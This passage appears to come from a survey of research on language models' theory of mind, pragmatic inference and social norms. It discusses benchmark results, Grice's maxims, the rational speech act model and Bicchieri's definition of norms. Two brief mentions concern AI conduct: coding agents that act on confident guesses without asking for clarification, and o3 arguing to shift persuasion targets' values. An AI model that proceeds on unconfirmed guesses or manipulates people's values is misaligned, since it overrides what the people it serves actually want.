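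These results show that a language model can predict an opponent's move without acting on the prediction, but the game has little to do with minds. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) repeats two criteria that the psychologists Quesque and Rossetti set for a real test of theory of mind. The task must require the test-taker to separate another's mental state from their own knowledge, and simpler processes must not be enough to pass it. A game against an opponent that always plays rock meets neither criterion, since a program that doesn't represent minds at all can learn to win. Riemer and colleagues accept this, and they care about whether a player adapts to its partner, even if it doesn't represent the partner's mind. But social awareness requires such a representation, so a high score in this game would not be evidence of social awareness.

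### The shopper who doesn't know

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested the supermarket case, with mouldy crisps in a can of Pringles in place of the milk. Each of its 1,147 stories has two sentences. One gives a fact that the main character is unlikely to know, and the other describes what the character does. The stories avoid words like "sees" and "thinks", which could signal to a model that someone's belief matters. Language models wrote 3,600 candidate stories, and Gu and colleagues kept only those that three human annotators all judged valid.

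Each story comes with three questions, each with two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 percent. In the story about Mary and the mouldy crisps, the questions are whether she is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report them, and, if she paid, whether that was reasonable. Gu and colleagues tested 21 models on these questions.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
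|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

The scores far below 50 percent are the most informative, because a model that was guessing would get about half of the judgments right. GPT-4o got 15 percent because it usually judged Mary as though she knew about the mould. In another story, a venomous snake is hidden in Emily's toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox to the community garden. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. When told to think step by step, it reasoned at length about the danger of the snake and gave the same answer, without considering that the neighbour could not know it was there.

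The judgment question can be read another way, though. Someone who calls it unreasonable to buy mouldy crisps may be judging the purchase and not Mary. The behaviour question is clearer, but a reader might still expect a two-sentence story that mentions mould to continue with Mary finding it. These readings could explain some of the errors but are unlikely to explain most of them, because the human annotators agreed on the expected behaviour and, according to Gu and colleagues, people answer the three questions more consistently than models do.

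Gu and colleagues repeated the awareness question and the model's own answer in the prompt before asking about behaviour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0 to 96.9 percent on behaviour and from 24.9 to 84.1 percent on judgment. GPT-4o's rose from 49.5 to 82.8 percent on behaviour, but only to 42.2 percent on judgment. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state barely helped. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could therefore use a belief once the prompt included it, and its main difficulty was recognising that the belief was relevant. GPT-4o had the same difficulty, and also had trouble with judgment even when the prompt included the belief.

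Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. In *Jev-ToM*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested several models on 891 of the SimpleToM questions. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model newer than GPT-5, got 49.7 percent right, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 67.0 percent. The much older and smaller Llama 3.1 8B got 65.3 percent. These scores can't be compared with those in the table above or used to measure the gap, because the models had to reply with only the label of an option and the paper reports a single score for the whole subset.

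### Choosing the same word

In *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model have to coordinate without communicating. They must find a Schelling point, an option that each player chooses because they expect the other to choose it. For example, two friends who lose each other at a station might both go to the main clock. The game is epistemic because the best choice changes with what each player knows about the other.

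In one scenario, one copy plays a tailor and the other a surgeon. Both see the words "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches", in random order, and they win only if they pick the same word. Each player learns from the prompt who knows whose profession.

| What the players know | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | stitches | It fits both professions |
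| The tailor knows about the surgeon, but not the reverse | scalpel | The surgeon has only one profession to go by |
| Neither knows the other's profession | bicycle | It favours neither profession |

Rocca and colleagues ran ten such scenarios on 14 models, with three versions of the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word almost every time in the first two conditions. Most of the others did so in about 20 to 30 percent of games when only one player was informed. That is better than chance, since two players choosing at random would both pick a particular word about 6 percent of the time (one in 16). The informed player usually caused the failure by choosing "fabric" or "stitches", even though the surgeon had no reason to think of tailoring. When neither player knew the other's profession, almost all the models failed, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled, unless the prompt told them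 to think about what the other player knew.

The models' written reasoning contained many plain errors about what the other player knew. But in many of the lost games, a model described both players' knowledge correctly and still picked the wrong word. SimpleToM reports the same gap between stating what someone believes and using that belief.

Two features of the design make the scores less certain. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the word lists, so it may have done well partly because the lists reflect its own word associations. Answers other than "bicycle" are also defensible when neither player is informed. A tailor who sees "scalpel" and "stitches" on the list could guess that the other player is a surgeon and choose "stitches". Rocca and colleagues did not test any people, so it is unclear how often two humans would both choose "bicycle".

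### Creating a belief

A model can also show that it understands beliefs by producing them. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, turned the Sally-Anne test around. Instead of asking where Sally will look, they gave the model a false belief to create and let it move people and objects between rooms. One goal was that Olivia should believe the laptop is in the break room when it is really in reception and she is in the cafeteria. A solution takes three steps:

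1. Bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, so that she sees it there.
2. Send Olivia to the cafeteria.
3. Move the laptop to reception while she can't see it.

Harder tasks combined up to three goals or involved beliefs about beliefs. Slater and colleagues also wrote a question-and-answer version of each task, in which the model read a story that achieved the goal and answered questions about where things were and who believed what. It had to get every question right to pass. These are the percentages passed on the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, calculated for the models from the reported counts:

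| | Answering questions | Acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84 | 34 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7 | 0 |
| People | not tested | 55 |

Three of the models have the familiar gap between answering questions and acting. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at answering questions but passed fewer than half as many tasks as GPT-5 when it had to act. GPT-5 has no such gap, and its answers hardly predict its actions. In 74 of the 102 tasks where it got a question wrong, it still created the right beliefs. On question-and-answer scores alone, GPT-5 would have ranked last of the four stronger models.

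GPT-5 also outperformed the human participants, but the comparison overstates its ability. The 40 people were paid online volunteers who had passed two practice tasks, and they had one attempt at each problem. Their success varied less than GPT-5's between settings such as a hospital and a wedding reception. The task also requires only simple reasoning about minds, because the characters go wherever the player sends them, want nothing, and believe exactly what they have seen. Much of the task is the kind of record-keeping that Yi and colleagues assigned to an ordinary program.

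GPT-5 passed 80 percent of these tasks but got only 64 percent of the behaviour questions right in SimpleToM, even though the reasoning there is much shorter. This is probably because Slater and colleagues' instructions tell the model which belief it has to create, so it can't overlook it. Nothing in the story about the crisps indicates that Mary's ignorance matters.

### Persuading someone whose views are hidden

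People rarely announce what they know and want, so a speaker may have to find out. To study this, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, built a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals, for instance on AI policy. Each proposal affects three things, such as safety, the speed of development and public trust, which makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine, including four that the target doesn't know.

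The persuader wants proposal A, and the target starts out preferring C. Learning two of the facts the target lacks would win the target over to A, but learning all of them would lead the target to choose B, so the persuader has to share some facts and withhold the others. The persuader can see what the target knows and values in the "revealed" condition, but has to ask in the "hidden" condition.

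Moore and colleagues ran the game with three kinds of target. The first was a bot that answered questions truthfully, never volunteered information and changed its choice only when the facts favoured a change. The second was a person playing a role with assigned values, and the third was a person acting on their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The persuaders were people and o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. The table shows the percentage of games in which the target chose the persuader's proposal.

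| Target | o3, hidden | People, hidden | o3, revealed | People, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 6 | 29 | 65 | 22 |
| Person with assigned values | 51 | 34 | 66 | 35 |
| Person with own values | 43 | 37 | 94 | 54 |

To see how poor a score of 6 percent is, consider a persuader who reveals facts at random. Two of the nine facts are needed, two would spoil the result and five make no difference. After n random disclosures, with repeats allowed, the chance of success is

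P = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the bracket is the chance of then mentioning both useful ones. The result is highest, at 7.5 percent, with six disclosures. When the bot's views were hidden, o3 did no better than this. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) found that OpenAI's earlier o1-preview also lost to people in the same game.

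o3 persuaded about half of the people whose views it couldn't see, but almost never persuaded a bot whose views were also hidden. Its lead over human persuaders was statistically significant only when the views were revealed.

### Why people were easier to persuade than the bot

One explanation is that persuading people takes little modelling of their minds. When the target was a person with assigned values and hidden views, o3 asked 0.4 questions per game about what the target knew or wanted, and volunteered 4.4 facts. Moore and colleagues worked out what the bot would have chosen after hearing the same facts. It would have sided with o3 in 2 percent of games, while the person did so in 51 percent. For human persuaders, the figures were 2 percent and 34 percent. Neither o3 nor the human persuaders won in the way the game's designers had intended.

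Part of the reason is that human targets volunteered what they cared about. When two proposals looked equally good, a person could give way without losing anything, but the bot kept its first choice. Targets with assigned values almost never made a worse choice than the bot would have made on the same information, so they were not being fooled. When people used their own values, o3 could also try to change what they cared about. In one conversation, it argued that tight safety controls often hide problems.

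This explains well how o3 could succeed without finding out what people thought, but it doesn't show that such knowledge is useless for persuasion. When people acted on their own values, o3's success rate rose from 43 percent to 94 percent if it could see their survey answers. The comparison rests on only 23 and 18 games, and it is no longer significant under looser rules for excluding games. Still, one would not expect such a rise if other people's minds didn't matter.

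The other possible explanation is that o3 failed with the bot for reasons unrelated to theory of mind. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the failure could reflect weak planning over several steps, poor memory for what o3 had learned, or a mismatch with a partner that breaks conversational norms by never volunteering anything. o3 could work out which facts to reveal, since it did so better than people when it could see the bot's views. It also asked the bot 4.7 questions per game, compared with 6.1 from people. But it disclosed 5.3 facts per game, compared with 2.5 from people, even though two were enough and revealing the wrong ones lost the game.

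o3 did badly, then, because it spoke before it had learned enough. Similarly, *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that in ordinary work, coding agents with vague instructions rarely ask for clarification and go ahead on a confident guess. This weakness matters a great deal for how a system treats its users, but it isn't specific to modelling minds. A mechanic who orders parts before inspecting the car makes the same mistake. A fairer test of theory of mind would include a version of the game in which a machine replaces the bot, and the player has to look up the machine's hidden settings before choosing the right two switches. If o3 failed just as often with the machine, the problem would be in gathering information and planning. Failing only with the bot would greatly strengthen the case that o3 has a specific weakness in modelling minds.

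Without that comparison, the results with the bot are good evidence that o3 can't reliably plan around mental states it has to discover, but they only weakly indicate which part of the task it fails at. The results with people show more firmly that a model's success at persuasion is very little evidence about its theory of mind.

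## Working out what a speaker means

People learn much of what they know about one another's beliefs and wishes from conversation, but speakers rarely spell out everything they mean. Working out the rest is called pragmatic inference. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she replies, "I have to work." She doesn't mention the party, but Alan understands that she isn't going, because he assumes she is answering his question and knows that she can't be at work and at a party at the same time.

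The philosopher Paul Grice introduced the term "implicature" for something a speaker conveys without saying it. Barb's implicature depends on Alan's question as well as on her words. If he had asked what she was doing today, he would have learned nothing about the party from "I have to work." A listener therefore can't look up the sentence's implicature like the meaning of a word.

### Grice's maxims

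Grice started from the idea that conversation is usually a joint activity. His cooperative principle, in the encyclopedia's wording, is "Contribute what is required by the accepted purpose of the conversation." Four maxims make it more specific:

- Quality: say only what you believe and have grounds for.
- Quantity: give as much information as the conversation needs.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

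The maxims describe what people expect of anyone who is cooperating, whether or not they are talking. A builder who needs a hammer expects a helper to hand over a hammer, not a tennis racket. Alan can use the same expectation to interpret Barb's reply, which would be irrelevant unless she thought work would keep her from the party. She knows he can work this out and does nothing to stop him, so she must mean that she isn't going.

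Speakers can also convey something by openly breaking a maxim. When a truck driver stuck in a blizzard tells his dispatcher that "the weather's lovely", he obviously doesn't mean it literally, so the dispatcher looks for another meaning. In Grice's best-known example, a professor recommends a student for a philosophy job by praising only the student's English and attendance. The reader concludes that the professor has nothing good to say about the student's philosophy.

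The maxim of quantity doesn't fully explain what listeners infer. Someone who says "Some athletes smoke" usually implies that not all of them do. The standard explanation is that a speaker who knew that all athletes smoke would have said so, because that is more informative. But "Several athletes smoke" is also more informative than "Some athletes smoke", and nobody takes a speaker who says "some" to be denying that several do. The maxim applies equally to the statements with "all" and "several", so it can't explain why listeners take the speaker to deny only one of them.

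Speakers don't always cooperate. A defendant asked in court whether he was in the bank on the day of the robbery might answer, "I took my mother to the hospital that day." He implies that he wasn't in the bank, and a sensible prosecutor understands the implication without trusting it. To interpret him well, she has to consider what he wants her to believe, which requires theory of mind.

### Taking an implicature back

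Barb could have added, "But I might be able to leave early." Alan would then no longer conclude that she isn't going, and she wouldn't have contradicted herself. Grice used this kind of cancellation as a test for implicature. Walczak (2016), in *On explicatures, cancellability and cancellation*, explains that an implicature can be cancelled in two ways. Suppose a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by says, "There is a garage round the corner." The passer-by implies that the garage is open, but can cancel the implicature explicitly by adding, "But it's closed." The context can also cancel it, since the same sentence implies nothing about opening hours if the listener only wants to know where the garages are.

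The test helps to separate implicature from three other ways of conveying something:

| | Example | What it conveys | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "All the guests ate the stew." | At least some of them did | The statement is false too |
| Presupposition | "Have you cheated again?" | You have cheated before | Neither "yes" nor "no" is a proper answer |
| Fixed idiom | "The video went viral." | It spread quickly among many people | The statement is false too |
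| Implicature | "Some of the guests ate the stew." | Not all of them did | The statement can still be true, and the speaker can add "in fact, all of them did" |

Grice did not consider the test decisive. As Walczak notes, people can say that Macbeth saw Banquo even though Banquo wasn't there, but this doesn't make Banquo's presence a mere implicature of "saw" in ordinary use.

Implicatures can also become idioms over time. Listeners once had to work out the metaphor in "going viral", but now people learn it as a set phrase. "Can you pass the salt?" is somewhere in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* explains that a hearer can infer a request from words in the form of a question, but this question is so common at dinner that a hearer could have learned what it is for.

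### A model of speaker and listener

The rational speech act model turns Grice's reasoning into a calculation. It describes a listener who thinks about a speaker, who in turn thinks about a simpler listener. With s for a state of the world and u for an utterance, its three steps are:

Literal listener: L₀(s | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(s) · P(s)

Speaker: S₁(u | s) ∝ L₀(s | u)^α

Pragmatic listener: L₁(s | u) ∝ S₁(u | s) · P(s)

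Here ⟦u⟧(s) is 1 if the utterance u is true in state s and 0 if it is false, and P(s) is how likely s was before anyone spoke. The symbol ∝ means that the values are rescaled to add up to 1. The speaker's rationality, α, is how strongly she prefers the utterance that best leads a literal listener to the truth. Some versions also give her other aims, such as politeness.

Suppose that either all the guests ate the stew or only some of them did, and that the two possibilities are equally likely. The speaker can say only "some" or "all", and her rationality parameter is 1.

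1. A literal listener who hears "some" learns only that at least one guest ate it. That is true in both states, so the probability of "not all" stays at 0.50.
2. If only some guests ate the stew, "all" would be false, so the speaker always says "some". If all of them ate it, "all" would lead the literal listener to the truth with probability 1, and "some" with probability 0.50. She therefore says "some" with probability 0.50 / (0.50 + 1), or one third.
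3. The pragmatic listener knows this. "Some" is three times as likely when only some guests ate as when all of them did, so the probability of "not all" is 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 0.75.

If the speaker's rationality is 4, she says "some" only about 6 percent of the time when all the guests ate, so the pragmatic listener's probability of "not all" rises to 0.94.

Background knowledge also affects the result. If the listener was already 90 percent sure that everyone had eaten the stew, hearing "some" raises the probability of "not all" only from 10 to 19 percent at a rationality of 1.

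The choice of alternatives matters even more. If the speaker could also say "some but not all" with no extra effort, she would say plain "some" a third of the time in either state. Hearing it would then leave the listener with a probability of 0.50 for each state, and the implicature would vanish. A modeller can bring it back by assuming that the longer phrase takes more effort, but the answer still depends on which phrases the modeller lists, as it did with "several".

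Researchers usually choose the alternatives by hand, which limits the model to a few prepared examples. In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression*, Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026) used language models to generate them instead. In three case studies, the language models reliably produced suitable alternatives but were less good at evaluating them, especially when the evaluation required a technical measure from linguistic theory rather than an intuitive judgment.

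### Implicatures in natural conversation

*A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for many later tests. In one of its stories, Nate is heading for the door when his wife points to the full garbage bag and asks whether he is going out. The possible answers include that she wants him to take the garbage out, which is correct, and that she wants to know his plans, which is the literal reading. The largest models tested, including OpenAI's text-davinci-002, are now obsolete. They did well overall but had trouble with jokes, irony and broken conversational maxims. When they were wrong, they mostly chose the literal reading.

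A much newer test also measures whether a model can drop an implicature. For *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) collected 271 remarks, each with an implied belief and a follow-up that weakens or cancels it. In one, a person who has offered to help hears, "I think Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks." This implies that the person could help by buying the drinks. The follow-up is "Though they must have gotten around to it by now."

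The ImplicatureX collection has four kinds of item. The scalar items use "some" to suggest "not all", and the discourse items come from newspaper articles. Of the conversational items, 144 come from earlier test sets and 50 from recorded telephone conversations.

If b is the implied belief, u the remark and v the follow-up, a model passes an item under these conditions:

- Recognition: P(b | u) > P(not b | u). After the remark, the model finds the belief more likely true than false.
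- Cancellation: P(b | u, v) < P(b | u). The follow-up makes the belief less likely.
- Belief update: the model meets both conditions.

Two linguists helped check the items. Then 90 crowdworkers rated how likely the beliefs were on a scale from 1 to 7, some with the follow-up and some without it. The table gives the percentage of items recognised, then the percentage updated correctly. Qwen 3 and GPT-5.4 both had reasoning turned on.

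| Kind of item | People | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 3 32B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar (46) | 100 / 100 | 96 / 72 | 93 / 91 | 83 / 80 |
| Discourse (31) | 90 / 90 | 94 / 61 | 90 / 84 | 84 / 81 |
| Conversational, from test sets (144) | 91 / 90 | 77 / 66 | 77 / 76 | 81 / 76 |
| Conversational, natural (50) | 78 / 72 | 60 / 36 | 42 / 40 | 44 / 34 |

In natural conversation, Llama 3.3 recognised the most implicatures of the largest models, 30 of 50 (60 percent), against 39 (78 percent) for people. Qwen 3 was the best of these models at updating, which meant recognising an implicature and then correctly dropping it. It did this for 20 of the 50 (40 percent), against 36 (72 percent) for people. Qwen 3 recognised only 21 implicatures, so its low updating score comes almost entirely from missing them in the first place. It was about as good as people at dropping the ones it had recognised.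 Llama 3.3 had a separate problem with updating, since it dropped only 18 of the 30 it recognised.

The gap in recognition is harder to interpret, because the study scored people and models differently. A model had to judge the belief more likely true than false, while people passed if their average rating was above their own usual rating. People had also practised on six examples and had to try again if they gave an implausible rating. Some of the natural implicatures are also weak. In one, "We're close to the golf course" is supposed to convey that the speaker's family plays golf near home. A model that answers "false" may have recognised the suggestion but judged that the remark doesn't establish it. The results show that large models are more reluctant than people to accept loose hints, but don't clearly show that the models fail to recognise them.

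GPT-5.4's results on cancellation have another flaw. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues estimated its probabilities from ten sampled answers, so if the model answered "false" all ten times after the first remark, the follow-up could not lower the estimate. This probably explains why the model passed only half the natural items even when the follow-up explicitly denied the implicature.

### Right answers without the remark

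Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also ran a control in which they gave the models neither the remark nor its context and asked only whether the implied belief was true. On the scalar items, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B still scored 100 percent.

They could do this because the beliefs are plausible on their own. For example, anyone who knows that taxes vary from place to place could agree, without hearing the conversation, that some places, but not all, "nail them for tax". So a perfect score on "some" is no evidence that a model inferred anything from the speaker's choice of word. The study didn't ask people the same question, and they might also have scored well.

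The control, in which models judged the same beliefs without reading the conversation, also helps explain why Gemma 3 4B, a small model, beat every large model in the table. It recognised 70 percent of the natural implicatures and updated correctly on 54 percent, but it accepted 92 percent of the same beliefs without the conversation. It was inclined to answer "true", and reading the conversation made it do so less often. GPT-5.4 accepted 20 percent without the conversation and 44 percent with it, so it was at least using what the speaker said. A fairer measure of pragmatic inference would measure how much the remark changes a model's answer.

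### Television dialogue in English and Chinese

The best models look better on another recent benchmark. In *PILAPS*, Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026) tested eight models on 1,886 multiple-choice questions, half in English and half in Mandarin Chinese. Some questions use short stories written for the purpose, and others use dialogue. The hardest come from two television comedies, *The Big Bang Theory* and *My Own Swordsman*. Ten native speakers of each language also answered these.

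The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the television dialogue, for native speakers and four of the models.

| | English humour | English irony | English maxims | Chinese humour | Chinese irony | Chinese maxims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 66 | 85 | 79 | 66.5 | 90 | 91 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 78 | 95 | 87 | 85 | 95 | 90 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62 | 85 | 65 | 78 | 78 | 88 |
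| Qwen3-32B | 50 | 50 | 52 | 42 | 85 | 52 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27 | 48 | 47 | 10 | 35 | 23 |

Gemini-3.5-Flash beat the native speakers on five of the six tasks, even though Cao and colleagues disabled or minimised the models' built-in reasoning. Most of the other models did much worse than people. The general claim that language models can't follow implied meaning in dialogue is therefore out of date, though it is still true of many models people use.

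Some of Gemini's lead could come from memorised scripts. The correct answer to each humour question is the punchline from the original script, and both shows aired long before these models were trained. Cao and colleagues changed the characters' names and condensed the scenes to make them harder to recognise, but left the lines mostly intact. The questions on irony and maxims are safer evidence because the researchers wrote those answer options themselves.

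Every model did worse on the television dialogue than on the short stories covering the same three phenomena. On English maxims, Llama-3.3-70B scored 75 percent with the stories and 47 percent with the dialogue. The dialogue may be harder because it requires a reader to combine hints from several turns. But models may also have seen the English stories in training, since Hu and colleagues used the same ones and they have been public for years.

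When models chose a wrong answer, it was usually the literal one. On the short stories, literal readings made up 79 percent of errors in English and 66 percent in Chinese. On Chinese television irony, they made up 76 percent of the models' errors and 15 percent of people's, though people made only about 20 errors, three of them literal. Prompting the models to consider what the speaker was thinking lowered the share of literal errors. On the short stories, though, many of the remaining errors were now wrong guesses at a hidden meaning, so noticing that a speaker isn't being literal was not enough to work out what the speaker meant.

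### Two ways of asking

People draw some scalar implicatures more often than others. "Some" strongly suggests "not all", but "The soup is warm" only weakly suggests that it isn't hot. Linguists call this variation scalar diversity. It makes a good test because a model can't pass by treating every weak word as ruling out a stronger one.

*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cho, 2026) tested 60 pairs of words, such as "good" and "excellent", in 6,000 sets of sentences. One method compared the probabilities a model gives to "The movie is not excellent" (the implicature) and "The movie is excellent" after "The movie is good". The other asked the model directly which of the two it could conclude. Models from the Qwen2 family rarely favoured the implicature by the first method, but often favoured it close to 100% of the time by the second. The two measures were only weakly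 correlated across items, typically at about 0.10 to 0.25.

Neither method is a reliable test of these models. The negative sentence contains an extra word, which tends to lower its probability however the model interprets the implicature. In the direct question, the implicature was always option 1, so a model that always chose "1" would have got a perfect score. The Qwen2 models seem to have done something like this, since in eight of nine combinations of model and prompt their answers hardly varied from one pair of words to another. A high score on this question suggests a problem, because a model that understood these words would infer "not all" from "some" more readily than "not hot" from "warm".

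Google's older Flan-T5 models did show graded differences under both methods. Cho tested no model with more than 7 billion parameters, so the study is more useful for learning how to test pragmatic inference than for judging what current models can do.

### Giving clues as well as reading them

A speaker also needs pragmatic inference to predict how a listener will interpret the words. *On the Same Wavelength?* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests both roles with the party game Wavelength. The speaker sees a target number on a scale between two opposites, such as hot (0) and cold (100), and gives a short clue. The listener then guesses the number. For a target of 70, one person wrote "early winter", and other people's guesses averaged 76.

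As listeners, the strongest models came close to human accuracy on 100 such problems. The average guesses of the best model in each family usually correlated with people's at above 0.9. The models tested included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. The models' guesses varied less than people's, so they captured the typical reading of a clue better than the range of readings.

Writing clues was harder. The table shows how far listeners' guesses were from the target when Qwen3 32B or people wrote the clues, so lower numbers are better.

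| Who wrote the clue | Error of human listeners | Error of Qwen3 32B as listener |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, answering directly | 15.48 | 14.39 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning step by step | 14.23 | 12.25 |
| Qwen3 32B, direct, with a listener check | 11.92 | 7.66 |
| Qwen3 32B, step by step, with a listener check | 11.61 | 6.79 |
| People | 8.98 | 9.85 |

The listener check comes from the rational speech act model. The language model generates 32 possible clues, estimates how a listener would interpret each one, and favours those likely to lead the listener to the target. For a target of 60 on a scale from short to long, Qwen3 32B's clue without the check was "jeans", and people guessed 84 on average. With the check, its clue was "novella", and the average guess was 49.

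The check uses only the model's own estimates of how a listener would respond. Qwen3 32B therefore already had useful information about its listener that it didn't fully use when it wrote clues directly. SimpleToM found a similar gap in models that correctly identified that a shopper was unaware of the mouldy crisps but didn't use this to predict what she would do.

With Qwen3 32B as the listener, its checked clues appeared better than the human ones, but human listeners did better with the human clues. A model may be better at writing clues for itself than for people, so a test of communication with people needs human listeners. The comparison probably favours the human writers somewhat, because the dataset keeps the clue that people understood best out of several for each problem.

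### Inference or learned habit

Models may simply have learned which phrases go with which meanings. After reading "some" used for "not all" many thousands of times, a model could give the right answer without considering why the speaker chose the word. The perfect scores without the remark fit this view. So does an experiment by Hu and colleagues, in which models lost relatively little accuracy on indirect requests and metaphors when they were given only the remark and the question, without the story. Models also kept reasonable scores on most tasks when the researchers shuffled the words of the story, which suggests that the models relied more on its vocabulary than on who did what.

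But people rely on habit too. Without the stories, Hu and colleagues' human participants also lost relatively little accuracy on indirect requests and metaphors, and much more on irony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the use of "some" to imply "not all" as a convention speakers pick up from one another. Grice's maxims alone can't explain why "some" suggests "not all" rather than "not several", so people probably rely partly on convention too. A model that has learned the convention has learned something competent speakers know, so the objection is serious only if the model can do nothing else.

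Cases where the habitual meaning is wrong, or where there isn't one, can show whether a model is working out what the speaker means or recalling a stored pairing. Suppose Fred asks, "Do you know whether all athletes smoke?" and Gina replies, "Some athletes smoke." She probably means that she doesn't know about the rest, but a model that relied only on a stored pairing of "some" with "not all" would conclude that some athletes don't smoke. Cancellation is a partial test of this kind, because a model with a fixed pairing would keep the habitual meaning even after a follow-up ruled it out. Qwen 3 32B usually passed this test, but the follow-up in the scalar items often contains the word "all", so a model could pass by detecting a clash between words.

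Wavelength is better evidence against the objection, because there is no stock phrase for 70 on a scale from hot to cold, but it still doesn't prove that the models reasoned about the speaker. General knowledge of how cold early winter is would be enough for a good guess, and adding the rational speech act calculation didn't make the models much more accurate as listeners. Qiu and colleagues propose that models learn much of pragmatics from text but still benefit from explicit reasoning in many cases.

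Differences between languages support the same conclusion. In PILAPS, the four models from English-speaking developers averaged 66 percent in English and 56 percent in Chinese, while the four from Chinese developers averaged 67 percent in English and 71 percent in Chinese. Reasoning about speakers should carry over between languages better than knowledge of local phrases does, so the first group's drop in Chinese suggests that the weaker models depend heavily on such knowledge, or that they read Chinese less well. Gemini-3.5-Flash scored 93 percent in both languages. This, together with its results on irony and broken maxims in long dialogue, makes it unlikely that the best models rely mostly on stored phrases.

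## Social norms and how they vary between societies

A guest who refuses food because manners require it is following a social norm, a rule of behaviour that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to think it should be followed. This definition comes from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society*. On her account, a rule is a social norm in a population if enough people meet two conditions:

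1. They know that the rule exists and which situations it applies to.
2. They prefer to follow it in those situations, provided that they believe enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and believe enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). Some people also need to believe that others may punish or reward them.

A norm can exist without anyone visibly obeying it. Bicchieri cites a study of the Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers who repaired their leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help they would later have to repay. They would have had no reason to avoid help without a norm of returning favours.

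Following a norm often requires giving something up. Suppose each of two flatmates would rather leave the kitchen for the other to clean. A flatmate who accepts a norm of sharing the work likes it best when both clean, then when neither does, then when only the other cleans, and least when she cleans alone. Bicchieri only ranks such outcomes, but they can be scored 3, 2, 1 and 0 for illustration. If p is the probability that the other flatmate will clean, cleaning is worth 3p on average and not cleaning is worth p + 2(1 − p), or 2 − p, so she should clean only if p is above one half. Finding a few dirty pans can lower her estimate of p enough that she stops cleaning, even if her view of what is fair stays the same.

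### Beliefs about beliefs

A normative expectation is a belief about what other people believe one should do, so it has the same structure as a second-order question about Sally and Anne. To predict whether a guest will refuse a first offer, an observer may have to consider what the guest thinks the host thinks guests should do. The guest can also be wrong about what the host thinks. In *Diagnosing Norms* (2016), Bicchieri describes pluralistic ignorance, in which people privately dislike a norm but each assumes that the others support it. For example, everyone at a dinner could find refusing twice tiresome but still do it because they think the others approve of it.

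People rarely reason through all this at the table. Bicchieri calls her definition a rational reconstruction and stresses that people often follow norms automatically. A language model could likewise store "refuse the first offer" as a fact about a country without representing anyone's expectations. Whether it represents them would become clear when they change, for example if the host announces that nobody in this house stands on ceremony.

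Some philosophers reject the idea that norms are built out of individual attitudes. Lawless argues in *Social Norms and Social Practices* that Bicchieri's theory wrongly treats people's attitudes and preferences as more basic than norms. But even if norms are more basic, an observer still needs to know what a particular guest expects to predict whether that guest will comply.

### Habits, conventions, moral rules and laws

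Norms are easy to confuse with other regular behaviour because two people can do the same thing for different reasons. The hard cases below are adapted from Bicchieri's two chapters.

| Kind of rule | Why people keep to it | A hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | It suits them, whatever others do | Students who wore T-shirts and flip-flops in the Pittsburgh snow surprised everyone. People there expect one another to wear coats, but they wear them to keep warm. |
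| Convention | They gain by doing what others do | Drivers condemn anyone who runs a red light, which looks like a norm. But most drivers would stop anyway, to avoid a crash. |
| Moral rule | Their own conviction | Someone who divides money equally in public but keeps more in secret treats fairness as a social norm. Someone who divides it equally either way treats it as a moral rule. |
| Law | The state has enacted it and can enforce it | Where the law forbids bribes and many people privately condemn them, bribery can still be widespread and tolerated. |

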